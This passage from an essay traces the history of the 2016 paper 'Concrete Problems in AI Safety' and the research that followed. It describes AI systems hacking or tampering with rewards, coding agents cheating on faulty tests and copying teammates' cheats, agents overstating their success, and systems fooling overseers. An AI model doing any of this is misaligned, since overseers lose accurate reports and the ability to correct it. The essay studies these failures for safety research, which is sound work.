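Brain's software was used throughout Google, so trouble with the company's products is an obvious possible motive for the paper. The clearest example came in 2015, when Google Photos, which sorts people's pictures automatically, tagged a Black person's photo of themselves as a gorilla. Google apologised. Amodei explained to Wiblin that most of the people in the training photos were white, and that the photos also contained many animals. When the network processed faces unlike those it had been trained on, it didn't flag them as unfamiliar. Staff had considered this kind of failure beforehand.

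The network was probably Brain's own. When Corrado and Olah answered questions on Reddit in September 2015, someone asked how Google Photos recognised what was in a picture. Corrado replied that his team had helped develop Inception, a neural network that won an image recognition contest in late 2014, and had put a version of it into the app for its launch the following spring. He said he enjoyed how quickly research could reach a product, but he did not discuss the incident, which showed the drawback of that speed.

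Amodei was careful about the subject while he worked at Google. In his June talk, he said only that a classifier could do something incredibly offensive, "for people who remember this". He named Google in the August interview, after he had left.

Still, the product explanation accounts for only a small part of the paper. The photo incident illustrates just one of the five problems, distributional shift, and the unreliable speech systems that worried Amodei came from Baidu rather than Google. Amodei and colleagues write that systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, have relatively limited potential to cause harm. They were more concerned about agents that act on their own, which were still rare in Google's products. Fairness, the most obvious lesson of the photo incident, appears only in their list of related topics.

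Amodei also expected companies to underinvest in this research. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk (2017) describes asking him that July why altruism should play a part, given that industry already wants its systems to do what people intend. Amodei answered that research on safety and transparency is useful in the short run but more useful in the long run, so companies will tend to spend too little on it. If he was right, product needs alone would not have led to the paper. Google's internal review of the photo failure might show whether any product team asked Brain for help, but it isn't public.

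Protecting its reputation gave Google another reason to approve the paper. In the company's blog post about it, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote of being a "responsible steward" of new technology. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that even small accidents could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems. Google also monitored what its researchers told reporters. Jack Clark, a journalist before he helped found Anthropic, recalled that he had to deal with Google's press office when he tried to interview Amodei at a conference in 2015.

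A cautious press office could easily have preferred that Google say nothing about AI safety. The paper describes many ways AI agents might do damage, with Google's name on the first page, and some researchers already feared that talk of safety would encourage stories about killer robots. Concern for reputation explains why Google would present a finished paper as a sign of responsibility, but there is no evidence that it led anyone to start writing one. Records of who reviewed the paper before release, and what changes they requested, would help a great deal in judging the role of reputation.

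DeepMind's announcement that it was working with Oxford researchers on a "kill switch" for AI came too late to have inspired "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper appeared barely two weeks afterward, as eWeek noted in *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016). That is too little time to produce a long paper with 170 references, and Karnofsky had already listed most of the problems in May. DeepMind could have helped less directly. Its founders had taken AI risk seriously for years, so Google's managers had already seen that a lab could study the subject and still do excellent research. Amodei and Olah do not mention this in their accounts, and no correspondence between DeepMind and Brain's leaders is available to check it.

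Friends and funders outside Google certainly influenced who wrote the paper. Amodei introduced himself in June as both a Brain researcher and an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Olah was 19 when he met Amodei and Kaplan on his first visit to the San Francisco area. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, according to "Gods and Demons", a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). These connections explain who joined and who read the drafts, but Open Philanthropy had no say over what Google published. Letters between Open Philanthropy and its advisers from the spring of 2016 could show whether it suggested the paper or only encouraged it.

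The simplest and best-supported explanation is that two researchers wanted to write the paper and worked in a place that let them. Amodei told jefftk that machine learning had many more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, so what people explored depended heavily on their interests. Google said Brain's members chose their own topics. Olah had unusual latitude even by that standard, and in the Reddit session he appeared as "a wandering machine learning researcher, presently hosted by Google". Judging by his remarks on Reddit that August, Dean was not hostile to the subject.

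The paper was still unusual for the lab. Corrado had said in the 2015 Reddit session that universities encourage researchers to take a stand and defend it, whereas people in industry "care less about making an argument, and more about what works". Amodei and Olah had written an argument, proposing experiments but reporting no results of their own, so they could not win over their colleagues in the usual way, by showing that something worked.

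Their freedom to choose a topic explains how they could start the paper, but not how it came out with Google's backing. The best evidence of how it got that backing is Olah's memory of his 20 conversations, together with the thanks to Dean, Corrado and the rest of the team. Olah did not say who he talked to, what they objected to, or whether he changed the paper to satisfy them.

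## How the paper turned accident risk into machine learning problems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built to meet it does something harmful and unexpected. The definition applies to systems of any intelligence, from a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt back on the floor to a superintelligent machine that turns people into paper clips. Amodei and colleagues could therefore set the extreme scenarios aside without denying them.

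The definition also excludes misuse and outsiders' attacks on working systems. A criminal who trains a program to break into websites gets the behaviour he wanted, so the result is not an accident.

### Three places where a design can fail

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective function, and then the system does harm however well it learns and however much data it has. Sometimes the designer knows the right objective, or could ask a person to judge each case, but can do so only occasionally, so the system has to extrapolate from a few judgements. In the remaining cases the objective is right but the system's knowledge is poor, because it is still learning, its training data were bad or its model was too simple.

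One way to tell whether an accident comes from a system's objective or from its learning is to ask whether the system would still do harm if it understood its surroundings perfectly. If so, the fault is in the objective, and if not, it is in the learning. Engineers can act on that answer, while most of the earlier debate about AI risk had not given them anything they could act on.

The five problems fall under these three headings, and the fictional cleaning robot illustrates each one.

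| What went wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that makes the job faster |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Objective too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it can't ask about every object |
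| Poor knowledge | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Poor knowledge | Distributional shift | Use factory-floor chemicals in an office |

The problems overlap. An easily measured substitute for an objective that is hard to evaluate is likely to ignore side effects and to be easy to hack, so weak oversight makes both of those problems worse.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested that side effects and reward hacking had received little study because an agent in a bare simulated world has little to break, and an agent must be fairly sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. They expected both problems to grow as researchers used more reinforcement learning, built richer environments and gave agents more autonomy, though this was still mostly a forecast in 2016.

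### Negative side effects

Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward depends only on moving the box, so the robot will break the vase if doing so is even slightly faster. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also has walls, sockets and furniture, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage.

The authors hoped that one penalty for side effects would work across many tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting. They also expected unplanned changes to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

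Their most direct remedy is an impact regulariser, an extra term in the objective function that penalises change to the environment. The simplest version penalises the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. They called this version very naive, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each second it takes. The straight route through the vase takes 4 seconds and scores 6. The detour takes 6 seconds and scores 4, so the robot breaks the vase. If the robot also loses 5 points for every object, apart from the box, that differs from its initial state, the straight route scores only 1. The detour still scores 4, so the robot goes around the vase.

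Then someone comes in and moves a chair to sit down. The chair is no longer where it started, so the robot loses 5 points for a change it didn't make, unless it spends 2 seconds putting the chair back. The table shows the robot's score for each plan, first with the penalty measured from the room's initial state, and then from the state the room would be in if the robot had stood still.

| Plan | No penalty | Measured from the initial state | Measured from standing still |
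|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the vase, leave the chair | 4 | −1 | **4** |
| Go round the vase, put the chair back | 2 | **2** | −3 |
| Break the vase, leave the chair | **6** | −4 | 1 |
| Break the vase, put the chair back | 4 | −1 | −6 |

With the naive penalty, the best plan is to take the chair away from the person who wants it. If blocking the door took less than 2 seconds, the robot would do even better by keeping people out. The penalty in the last column removes this incentive. The chair would have moved even if the robot had done nothing, so the robot is penalized only for the vase.

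Standing still is also a problematic standard of comparison, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying something heavy may do more damage than one that keeps going. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the robot with a clumsy but safe way of doing the job instead. They also warned that the result depends on how the program represents the room. For example, a spinning fan could count as unchanging or as always changing.

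Another of their remedies penalises an agent for having influence at all, so that a cleaning robot would avoid taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is roughly how much information an agent's possible actions could carry about its future state. An agent locked in a room has little empowerment, and would have more if it had the key. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can only press it or not. A penalty on empowerment might even lead the robot to smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

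"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a small experiment in which an agent has to move a block through a room full of vases. The layout changes every episode, and the agent isn't explicitly told to avoid the vases. If the penalty works there, researchers could try it in real environments and then on unfamiliar tasks.

Comparison with inaction has since become the usual approach, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) rejects the initial state as a baseline for the same reason as the example above, and compares each step with doing nothing at that step, so that the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for one action. Newer penalties also count the options that an action closes off. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on one of these penalties and adjusts its strength while the agent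 runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often the agent breaks its limits.

Agents built on language models need something similar. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 150 ordinary tasks and checked both whether the agent finished and whether it caused a particular harm on the way. In one task, the user wanted a script that merges two files and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent managed this by emptying the second file. This is almost exactly the vase problem that the 2016 paper described. The leading agents finished 95 per cent of the tasks, but only 37 per cent without causing the harm. The harm rate doesn't represent everyday use, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which some weaker agent had already caused the harm.

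### Reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design a circuit that kept time. It instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer, which met the formal objective even though the circuit wasn't a clock. For a learning program, a flaw in the scoring is part of the environment, so exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy.

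A sceptic could say that the designer had simply chosen a bad objective and should choose a better one. The authors replied that bad objectives have general causes, which researchers can study:

- A robot sees only part of the office, so designers reward it for what it sees. It can then score well by closing its eyes.
- Complicated systems have more bugs, and some of those bugs will affect the reward.
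- An abstract goal needs a learned model to judge whether the agent has met it, and adversarial examples can fool such models.
- A measure often stops being useful once it becomes a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. A robot that earns points for using cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain.
- Some objectives feed on themselves. If software shows popular adverts in larger type, they attract more clicks and become more popular still.
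- Something physical has to compute the reward, such as a sensor or a chip, and an agent could tamper with it.

The authors thought the last of these was particularly hard to prevent. They worried about it most when a person supplies the reward, because the agent might then gain by coercing that person.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists ten partial remedies for reward hacking and acknowledges weaknesses in several. Capping the reward rules out rare strategies with enormous payoffs, but a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can still reach the cap by shutting its eyes. Combining several different rewards makes hacking harder, unless the same trick works on all of them. Designers could train the reward function in advance and freeze it so that the agent can't influence it, but then it can't improve either. They could also make the reward function an agent that searches for situations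 the first agent scores highly and people would not. This second agent would have to be more powerful than the one it checks.

Two other remedies deal with tampering. If an agent plans ahead, designers could penalise it for planning to replace its reward function, before it does so. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compares this with a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug but does not want to become an addict. Designers could also leave a deliberate loophole as a trip wire and stop any agent that uses it, though a capable agent might recognise the trip wire and cause harm in other ways.

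Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment based on the "delusion box", an existing test in which an agent can distort its own perceptions and so appear to collect a high reward. Earlier researchers had artificially added the box to a simulated world. Amodei's group wanted worlds where such chances arise naturally, for example a detailed physics simulation in which an agent can alter the light around its own camera. A successful agent would keep working on the real goal.

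Reward hacking is now common enough in coding agents that researchers study how it spreads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites the 2016 paper for the definition. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and explained how to report a task the agent couldn't complete. Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44 per cent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent for the rest.

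Goodhart's law explains part of this. When Vaid added a sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Another experiment used an AI reviewer, similar to the separate checker suggested in 2016. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The 2016 remedies all concern one agent and its reward, and a checker that catches the first cheat doesn't stop other agents from learning from it.

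The figures come from a single OpenAI model, and the effect varied a good deal between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied a cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results measure how easily cheating spreads rather than how often it starts in ordinary work.

### Scalable oversight

A robot that asks the owner about every object before throwing it away will never make a mistake, but nobody would buy it. Amodei gave a harder example in the interview that Conn published. A person clearing a desk knows that yesterday's concert ticket is rubbish and tomorrow's is valuable. A robot needs to make many judgements like this after asking only a few questions.

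The designers' true objective may be how happy a user would be after spending hours examining the robot's work. A user can't do that after every training run, so the designers rely on quicker signs, such as whether the user looks pleased or the floor is visibly dirty.

The paper's main proposal is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an idea from Christiano's blog in which the agent sees only some of its rewards, though its designers judge it on every episode. Suppose a robot cleans 1,000 offices during training and a person inspects and scores 100 of them, chosen at random. The simplest method, learning from the 100 scores and ignoring the other 900 offices, would be very slow.

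A better method would use the 100 inspections to learn which easily checked signs predict a good score. The robot might discover that offices usually score well when the owner answers yes to "is the room clean?", and later that owners usually answer yes when no dirt is visible. It could then estimate its score for the 900 offices that nobody inspected, giving less weight to uncertain estimates. The method succeeds if the robot learns almost as quickly as it would have with all 1,000 scores.

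Amodei and colleagues hoped this would also discourage cheating. If the robot hides dirt under the rug, the owner's reaction no longer predicts what a full inspection would find, so the robot loses easily obtained information that it needs. The approach works only if inspections are thorough enough to find the dirt.

The paper's first proposed experiment gives the agent its reward in a random 10 per cent of episodes while it learns something easy, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The next uses Atari games, where an agent might learn to read the score on the screen and need very few direct rewards. It could learn even more efficiently if it chose which moments to have scored. In the last stage, people would supply the rewards. The 2017 method of learning from human comparisons, which Amodei and Christiano helped to develop, came close to this.

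"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers a hierarchy in which a top-level agent hands out tasks and rewards to agents below it. People then need to score only the top agent, and only occasionally. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the lower agents may fail to serve the top agent's goal, just as the top agent may fail to serve its owners.

Much of the later research has been on debate, in which AI systems argue for and against an answer in front of a less capable judge. The results so far are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing judges' accuracy before and after they heard the same debater. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about using AI judges to produce training rewards. But it also cites a 2025 study in which every oversight method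 tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank the methods for agents in real use.

### Safe exploration

Amodei and colleagues wanted agents to use prior knowledge to avoid dangerous actions while exploring. Someone who wants to learn about tigers, for example, needs to know very little to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. Common exploration methods didn't make this kind of distinction. Some take a random action now and then, and others treat anything untried as promising, so a robot using them might put a mop in an electrical outlet. An agent that explores by following a consistent plan could be more dangerous than a random one, since it may pursue a bad idea for longer.

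Engineers usually guarded against such accidents with hand-written rules. They might program a robot helicopter to override its learned behaviour and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This is sensible when a machine can fail in only a few known ways, but an agent running a power grid can fail in far too many ways for engineers to write a rule for each.

The authors thought safe exploration was probably the most studied of their five problems, and they mostly sorted existing ideas. An agent can learn from an expert's demonstrations, so that it has less to explore, or it can explore in a simulator, though no simulator captures everything. Its designers can judge it by its worst results instead of its average, or let it experiment freely where mistakes are recoverable. For example, a small drone high in the air has time to recover from a bad manoeuvre, and it can dive safely as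 long as a trusted controller could still pull it out. Google Brain researchers later returned to reversible actions in their work on agents that reset their surroundings.

A person could approve a robot's risky actions, but the robot may take too many of them, or take them too fast, for the person to review each one. The robot would also have to recognise which actions need approval and find something safe to do while it waits.

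"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes an experiment using a collection of small simulated worlds with different kinds of trap. The traps should follow enough of a pattern for a clever agent to foresee them, and one agent design should eventually cope with every world. The traps need to vary because an agent can easily memorise a single type of disaster.

The trusted-controller idea has developed furthest. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) built a learner that tries new behaviour but hands control to a cautious controller when the predicted harm might exceed a fixed budget. They proved that the learner will very probably stay within the budget throughout training, and tested it on real hardware. The proof requires that the cautious controller is already safe and that the surroundings respond fairly smoothly to the robot's actions, so it would not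 cover a robot in a completely unfamiliar place.

An existing safety layer also slowed a robot's learning, especially early in training, according to *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes restricting only movements towards danger. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) also report success on real robots, but still call safe exploration "a fundamental challenge" that limits the use of learning agents outside the lab.

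### Distributional shift

A robot that has cleaned only factories may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office dog with soap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats poor performance in a new place as expected and is more concerned that the robot would not detect it. The goal was a system that does well on unfamiliar data most of the time and can detect when it is doing badly. Otherwise a safety check can fail silently, because the vision system that checks whether the route is clear may also be confidently wrong.

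Take a speech recogniser that gets 5 per cent of words wrong in quiet recordings and 40 per cent wrong in noisy ones. In its training data, 10 per cent of the words come from noisy recordings. Its overall error is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

Its owners then put it in cars, where half the words are noisy:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%.

The recogniser hasn't changed, but its error rate has more than doubled. Anyone who relied on the original test would be badly misled.

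Reweighting can predict the new error rate without any transcripts from the cars. If *p*₀(*x*) is how common an input is in training and *p*\*(*x*) is how common it is in use, each training example counts *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*) times. A quiet word counts about 0.56 times (0.5/0.9), and a noisy word counts 5 times (0.5/0.1). In a test of 1,000 words, the recogniser makes 45 errors on the 900 quiet words and 40 on the 100 noisy ones. After reweighting, these become 25 and 200, for a total of 225 errors per 1,000 words, or 22.5 per cent.

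Amodei and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the method. It assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes, which nobody can test without labelled data from the new setting. The estimate also becomes unreliable when the two settings differ a lot. If only 1 training word in 1,000 were noisy, that one word would count 500 times, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on whether the recogniser got it right. If the training data had no noisy speech at all, the method could not produce an estimate.

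"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses what a system should do once it detects that its predictions are probably unreliable. It can ask a person, if there is time. An agent could also move closer to a speaker it can't hear, or try a doubtful chemical reaction on a small scale first. As far as its authors knew, researchers had barely explored this.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed building a speech recogniser that could indicate when its transcriptions were uncertain. The system would train on one standard dataset, and its confidence would have to match how often it was right on noisy and accented speech from other sources, without any loss of accuracy on the original data.

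Speech recognisers still perform poorly in the conditions that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described. In *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of British accents and voice assistants for banking, the average word error rate rises from 6.0 per cent on clean speech to 28.6 per cent when several disturbances combine. Overconfidence also persists, at least in small models. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) reports a word error rate of 84 per cent for the 100 noisy recordings on which one small model was most confident, higher than the model's rate on the full test set.

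Newer methods do better on familiar kinds of speech. The recogniser in *Earlybird* (2026) is right 91 to 96 per cent of the time when its confidence is at least 0.9, but its confidence is less reliable on spoken commands unlike its training data. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) adds a separate confidence estimator, which cuts the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in conversational speech from about 25 percentage points to under 8. But the estimator learned from the same collection of conversations, so this result doesn't meet the 2016 conditions.

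Agents have a similar weakness. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models the same tasks with and without complications, such as a friend asking for a change that the user didn't want, or a booking tool failing without showing whether it had bought the ticket. With the complications, the average pass rate fell from 69.5 to 31.3 per cent, and the share of runs in which the agent overstated its success rose from 27.4 to 61.4 per cent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned of this kind of silent failure in 2016.

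### Older ideas under new names

Readers who had followed the superintelligence debate recognised several of these problems. Krakovna described reward hacking as "also known as wireheading", the older term for an agent that takes control of its own reward. The paper lists wireheading as only one of six causes of reward hacking, alongside those it illustrates with bleach and adverts. The term "reward hacking" grouped a worry about superintelligence with video game glitches that machine learning researchers had seen for themselves.

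"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" recast Stuart Armstrong's idea of "low impact" agents as the machine learning problem of avoiding negative side effects. The paper also suggests making an agent indifferent to certain things, such as what its reward function is, which resembles Armstrong's earlier proposal of "utility indifference".

Amodei said in Conn's interview that if an AI system more powerful than people had these same problems, the result would be something like Bostrom's scenarios. His disagreement with the people who worried about those scenarios was "more tactical". He wanted a cycle in which researchers test a system, find that it has one part of a problem and not another, and try again.

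This preference for testing also explains most of what the paper leaves out. It has no heading for agents that gather resources, deceive their overseers or prevent people from switching them off, though all three were central to the older literature. The paper mentions the shutdown problem only in brackets. To deceive an overseer, an agent needs some idea of what the overseer believes, and the game-playing agents of 2016 had none, so there was little to experiment on.

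The new names are still in use. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tests AI agents under the headings of negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift, though Olah may think the list hasn't held up well.

### MIRI's demand for methods that outlast today's systems

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's machine learning agenda from the same year, covers eight topics, several of which overlap with the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that they differed from Amodei's group mainly in choosing broader and less explored topics. But their stricter standard for solutions matters more for judging the remedies in *Concrete Problems*. By this standard, a method fails if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or being unable to think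 of some strategy, because a more capable system may discover the fact or think of the strategy.

Several of the 2016 remedies fail this test. A trip wire works only while the agent doesn't recognise it, and combining several rewards works only while the agent can't fool them all. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to put a sandwich in a room, where a camera, a scale and a person check the result. The system could satisfy all three with a realistic picture, a rock of the right weight and a trick that gets the person to press the approval button. Adding sensors would make the deception harder but not impossible.

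They also found a flaw in impact penalties that affects even the better version in the vase example. Suppose a system must build a house for a family while changing as little else as possible, compared with doing nothing. If the family moves in, the changes to their lives over the following years all count as impact. The system can reduce its penalty by building the house and then keeping the family out.

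They argue that cost is only part of the difficulty of oversight. A program that writes novels might plagiarise one, and even a human reader smarter than the program could miss it, because copying a book is easier than detecting the copy.

Amodei and his co-authors had replies to much of this criticism. They had already admitted many of the flaws and called their ideas preliminary. Amodei's case for testing also applies, since researchers learn which methods break by trying them. Nobody had a method that met MIRI's standard. Taylor and colleagues concede that the existing designs for agents that accept shutdown, including some by MIRI's own staff, "leave much to be desired". They also didn't want researchers to choose between the two agendas. They called the Google-led paper valuable and thanked Christiano, and to a lesser extent Amodei and Olah, for many of their initial ideas.

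Later evidence partly supports both sides. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested still caused the harm, even though they were all stronger than the ones used to find the harmful tasks. Studying a problem in weak systems can therefore reveal something about stronger ones, as Amodei had hoped. But researchers also found that oversight methods weaken as the supervised system improves, as MIRI had warned, so a remedy that works in an experiment today may fail on stronger systems.

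### Raji and Dobbe on real accidents

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe of the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre that studies the social effects of AI, made a different criticism. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), they took three of the five problems, found real cases that seemed to fit them and looked at what had gone wrong.

For safe exploration they chose self-driving cars, whose makers collect training data on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crossing, and the driver who was supposed to intervene was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how their drivers behaved, but rarely did. American crash investigators attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a Tesla crash in Florida, six weeks before the 2016 paper appeared,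 the driver could likewise have overridden the car's Autopilot at any time but had come to rely on it too much.

Their example of the scalable oversight problem is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system was trained on official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. The paper's account of using substitutes that are easier to evaluate than the real objective fits this example quite well, except that the obstacle was the law rather than the effort of evaluation.

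Their example of side effects is Netflix, which released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations and then faced a lawsuit over privacy. They argue that the company gained from something that harmed other people, and that such harms are often known in advance. They also include the harms of building AI systems, such as badly paid labelling work and the energy used in training.

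Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers should study engineering practice as well as theory, check their categories against real cases, and let the people affected help decide what counts as safe. They accept that the existing terms capture a range of real issues. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe made the same complaint about an international report on AI safety.

The Netflix case is the easiest to answer because a harm that a company foresees and accepts is not an accident by the paper's definition. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported separate work on privacy, fairness and policy. They also wrote that good general methods would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about each system.

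The Uber case is harder, because it was plainly an accident and the car already had a human overseer. The paper discusses human oversight of exploration, but the risk it describes is that people will be too slow or too few. It doesn't cover an overseer who has stopped paying attention, or an employer who doesn't check. Better software might well have saved the woman's life, so the technical problem was real, but a company could adopt every remedy in the paper and still put an inattentive driver in the car.

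## How Google presented the paper to the public

Few people outside machine learning were going to read such a long technical paper. Most journalists who covered it worked from a post of about 400 words that Olah wrote for Google's research blog, so his choice of words and examples mattered a good deal.

The authors released the paper on Tuesday 21 June 2016 on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before peer review. OpenAI announced "today's paper" on its own blog the same day. Google's site dates Olah's post, "Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion", to 22 June, but press reports date it to 21 June. The press reports are probably right, because MIT Technology Review quoted the post in an article that described the paper as "released today".

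### What the post left out

Olah wrote that AI would probably be "overwhelmingly useful and beneficial for humanity", but that a responsible steward of new technology should still think through the risks. He said most discussion of those risks had been very hypothetical, and he wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. He then listed the five problems, mostly in wording close to the paper's introduction.

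Olah's post refers to "challenges" and "risks" but never uses the word "accident", which Amodei and colleagues define in their abstract and build the whole paper around. He also chose milder examples. The paper describes a robot that might throw out someone's phone because it can't check with its owner often enough, while Olah wrote that a system that asks for feedback too often "would be annoying". The paper's cleaning robot might switch off its own vision or hide from people who could point out new messes, but the one in the post only covers messes up.

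Olah also left out the larger stakes. Amodei and colleagues wrote that small accidents were a very concrete threat in machine learning systems that might control industrial processes and health equipment. They found the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge, but still thought it prudent to develop an approach to safety that would hold up as systems became more powerful. Olah came closest to this when he said the problems would matter "as we apply AI in more general circumstances".

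He called the five problems "long-term research questions" and "minor issues today", while the paper presents them as ready for experiments. Both can be true, since a problem may do little damage now and still be ready to study. But "long-term" and "minor" make the work sound as if it can wait, and Amodei and Olah had set out to change that attitude among their colleagues.

The word "minor" is also hard to reconcile with the Google Photos incident of the year before. The post doesn't mention that failure or any Google product. It doesn't name the Brain team or Olah's co-authors, and it doesn't commit Google to any budget, staff or deadline.

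Olah was modest about the research. He acknowledged that other researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of the problems, and wrote that a lot more work remained.

### The other announcements

Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote OpenAI's announcement, clearly for other researchers. They used the word "accidents" and explained that preventing them means getting AI systems to do what people actually want. They acknowledged that many people in the field wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. They answered that the problems were "very practical", and that some were already being added to OpenAI Gym, a free collection of simulated tasks for training agents.

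Their language was somewhat stronger than Google's. They asked whether agents could learn about their surroundings without "catastrophic actions", and put the old term "wireheading" in a heading beside "reward hacking". On scalable oversight, they called the difference between easy measurements and what people really care about an important source of accident risk, and Google's post has no equivalent sentence.

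OpenAI's announcement used equally domestic examples. In one, an agent avoids looking for dirty surfaces, or makes new ones so that it can clean them. In another, an agent has to move an object without breaking anything. The homely tone of both announcements came from the paper. Caution in Google's press office can't be the main reason for it, because OpenAI had no household products to protect and used the same kind of story.

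Karnofsky took a very different tone on 22 June, when he recommended the paper as a guide to the research on risks from advanced AI that Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. Krakovna wrote on the Future of Life Institute's website the same day that the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety, "from cleaning robots to higher-stakes applications".

Someone who read only Google's post would have seen the paper as a list of well-defined engineering problems, while Open Philanthropy's readers would have taken it as a sign that work on a much more serious danger could begin. The paper supports both readings, but Google's account was the narrowest of the four accounts.

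### How the press read it

MIT Technology Review described Google as trying to "carve out a middle way" between people who warned about superintelligent machines and experts who thought such talk was harming the field. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had complained that discussions of AI's dangers were too vague for scientists to act on. He told the magazine that Google's scenarios were specific enough for real research, though he wasn't sure the experiments would prove useful. "It's the right people asking the right questions," he said, adding that time would tell about the answers.

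That was close to the response Amodei had hoped for. A known sceptic had accepted the questions without having to accept anything about superintelligence.

According to the same article, DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, had set up an ethics board to consider the possible downsides of AI, but nobody had disclosed its members. In his post, Olah promised "open" work on safety, a standard that his paper met but other parts of Google's effort did not.

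Other reporters mostly enjoyed the cleaning robot. Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016) told readers they could put away their plans for underground bunkers. The article reprinted Olah's list of problems almost unchanged, but its writer had also looked at the paper and quoted its warning that small accidents could cause a "justified loss of trust in automated systems". The writer described the main worry as real damage from sloppy design.

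Gizmodo mocked the paper in *Google’s AI Safety Rules Are Way More Boring Than Asimov’s*. It opened with "Good news, everyone" and joked that Google didn't want a robot to knock over grandma's vase. Gizmodo suggested that the mild examples made sense if Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, thought little of fears about AI, but then asked why the company was working on a kill switch.

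Android Authority made the opposite complaint, that Google had carefully picked relatively harmless examples of what Nick Bostrom calls the control problem, even though failing to solve it could end in "existential catastrophe". The criticism applies more to Olah's post than to the paper. Amodei and colleagues openly set the extreme scenarios aside, which lets readers disagree with that decision, while Olah told his readers only that earlier discussion had been speculative.

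MIRI's newsletter was more welcoming than Android Authority. It called the agenda "very promising" and pointed readers to coverage by Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review.

### DeepMind's interruptible robots

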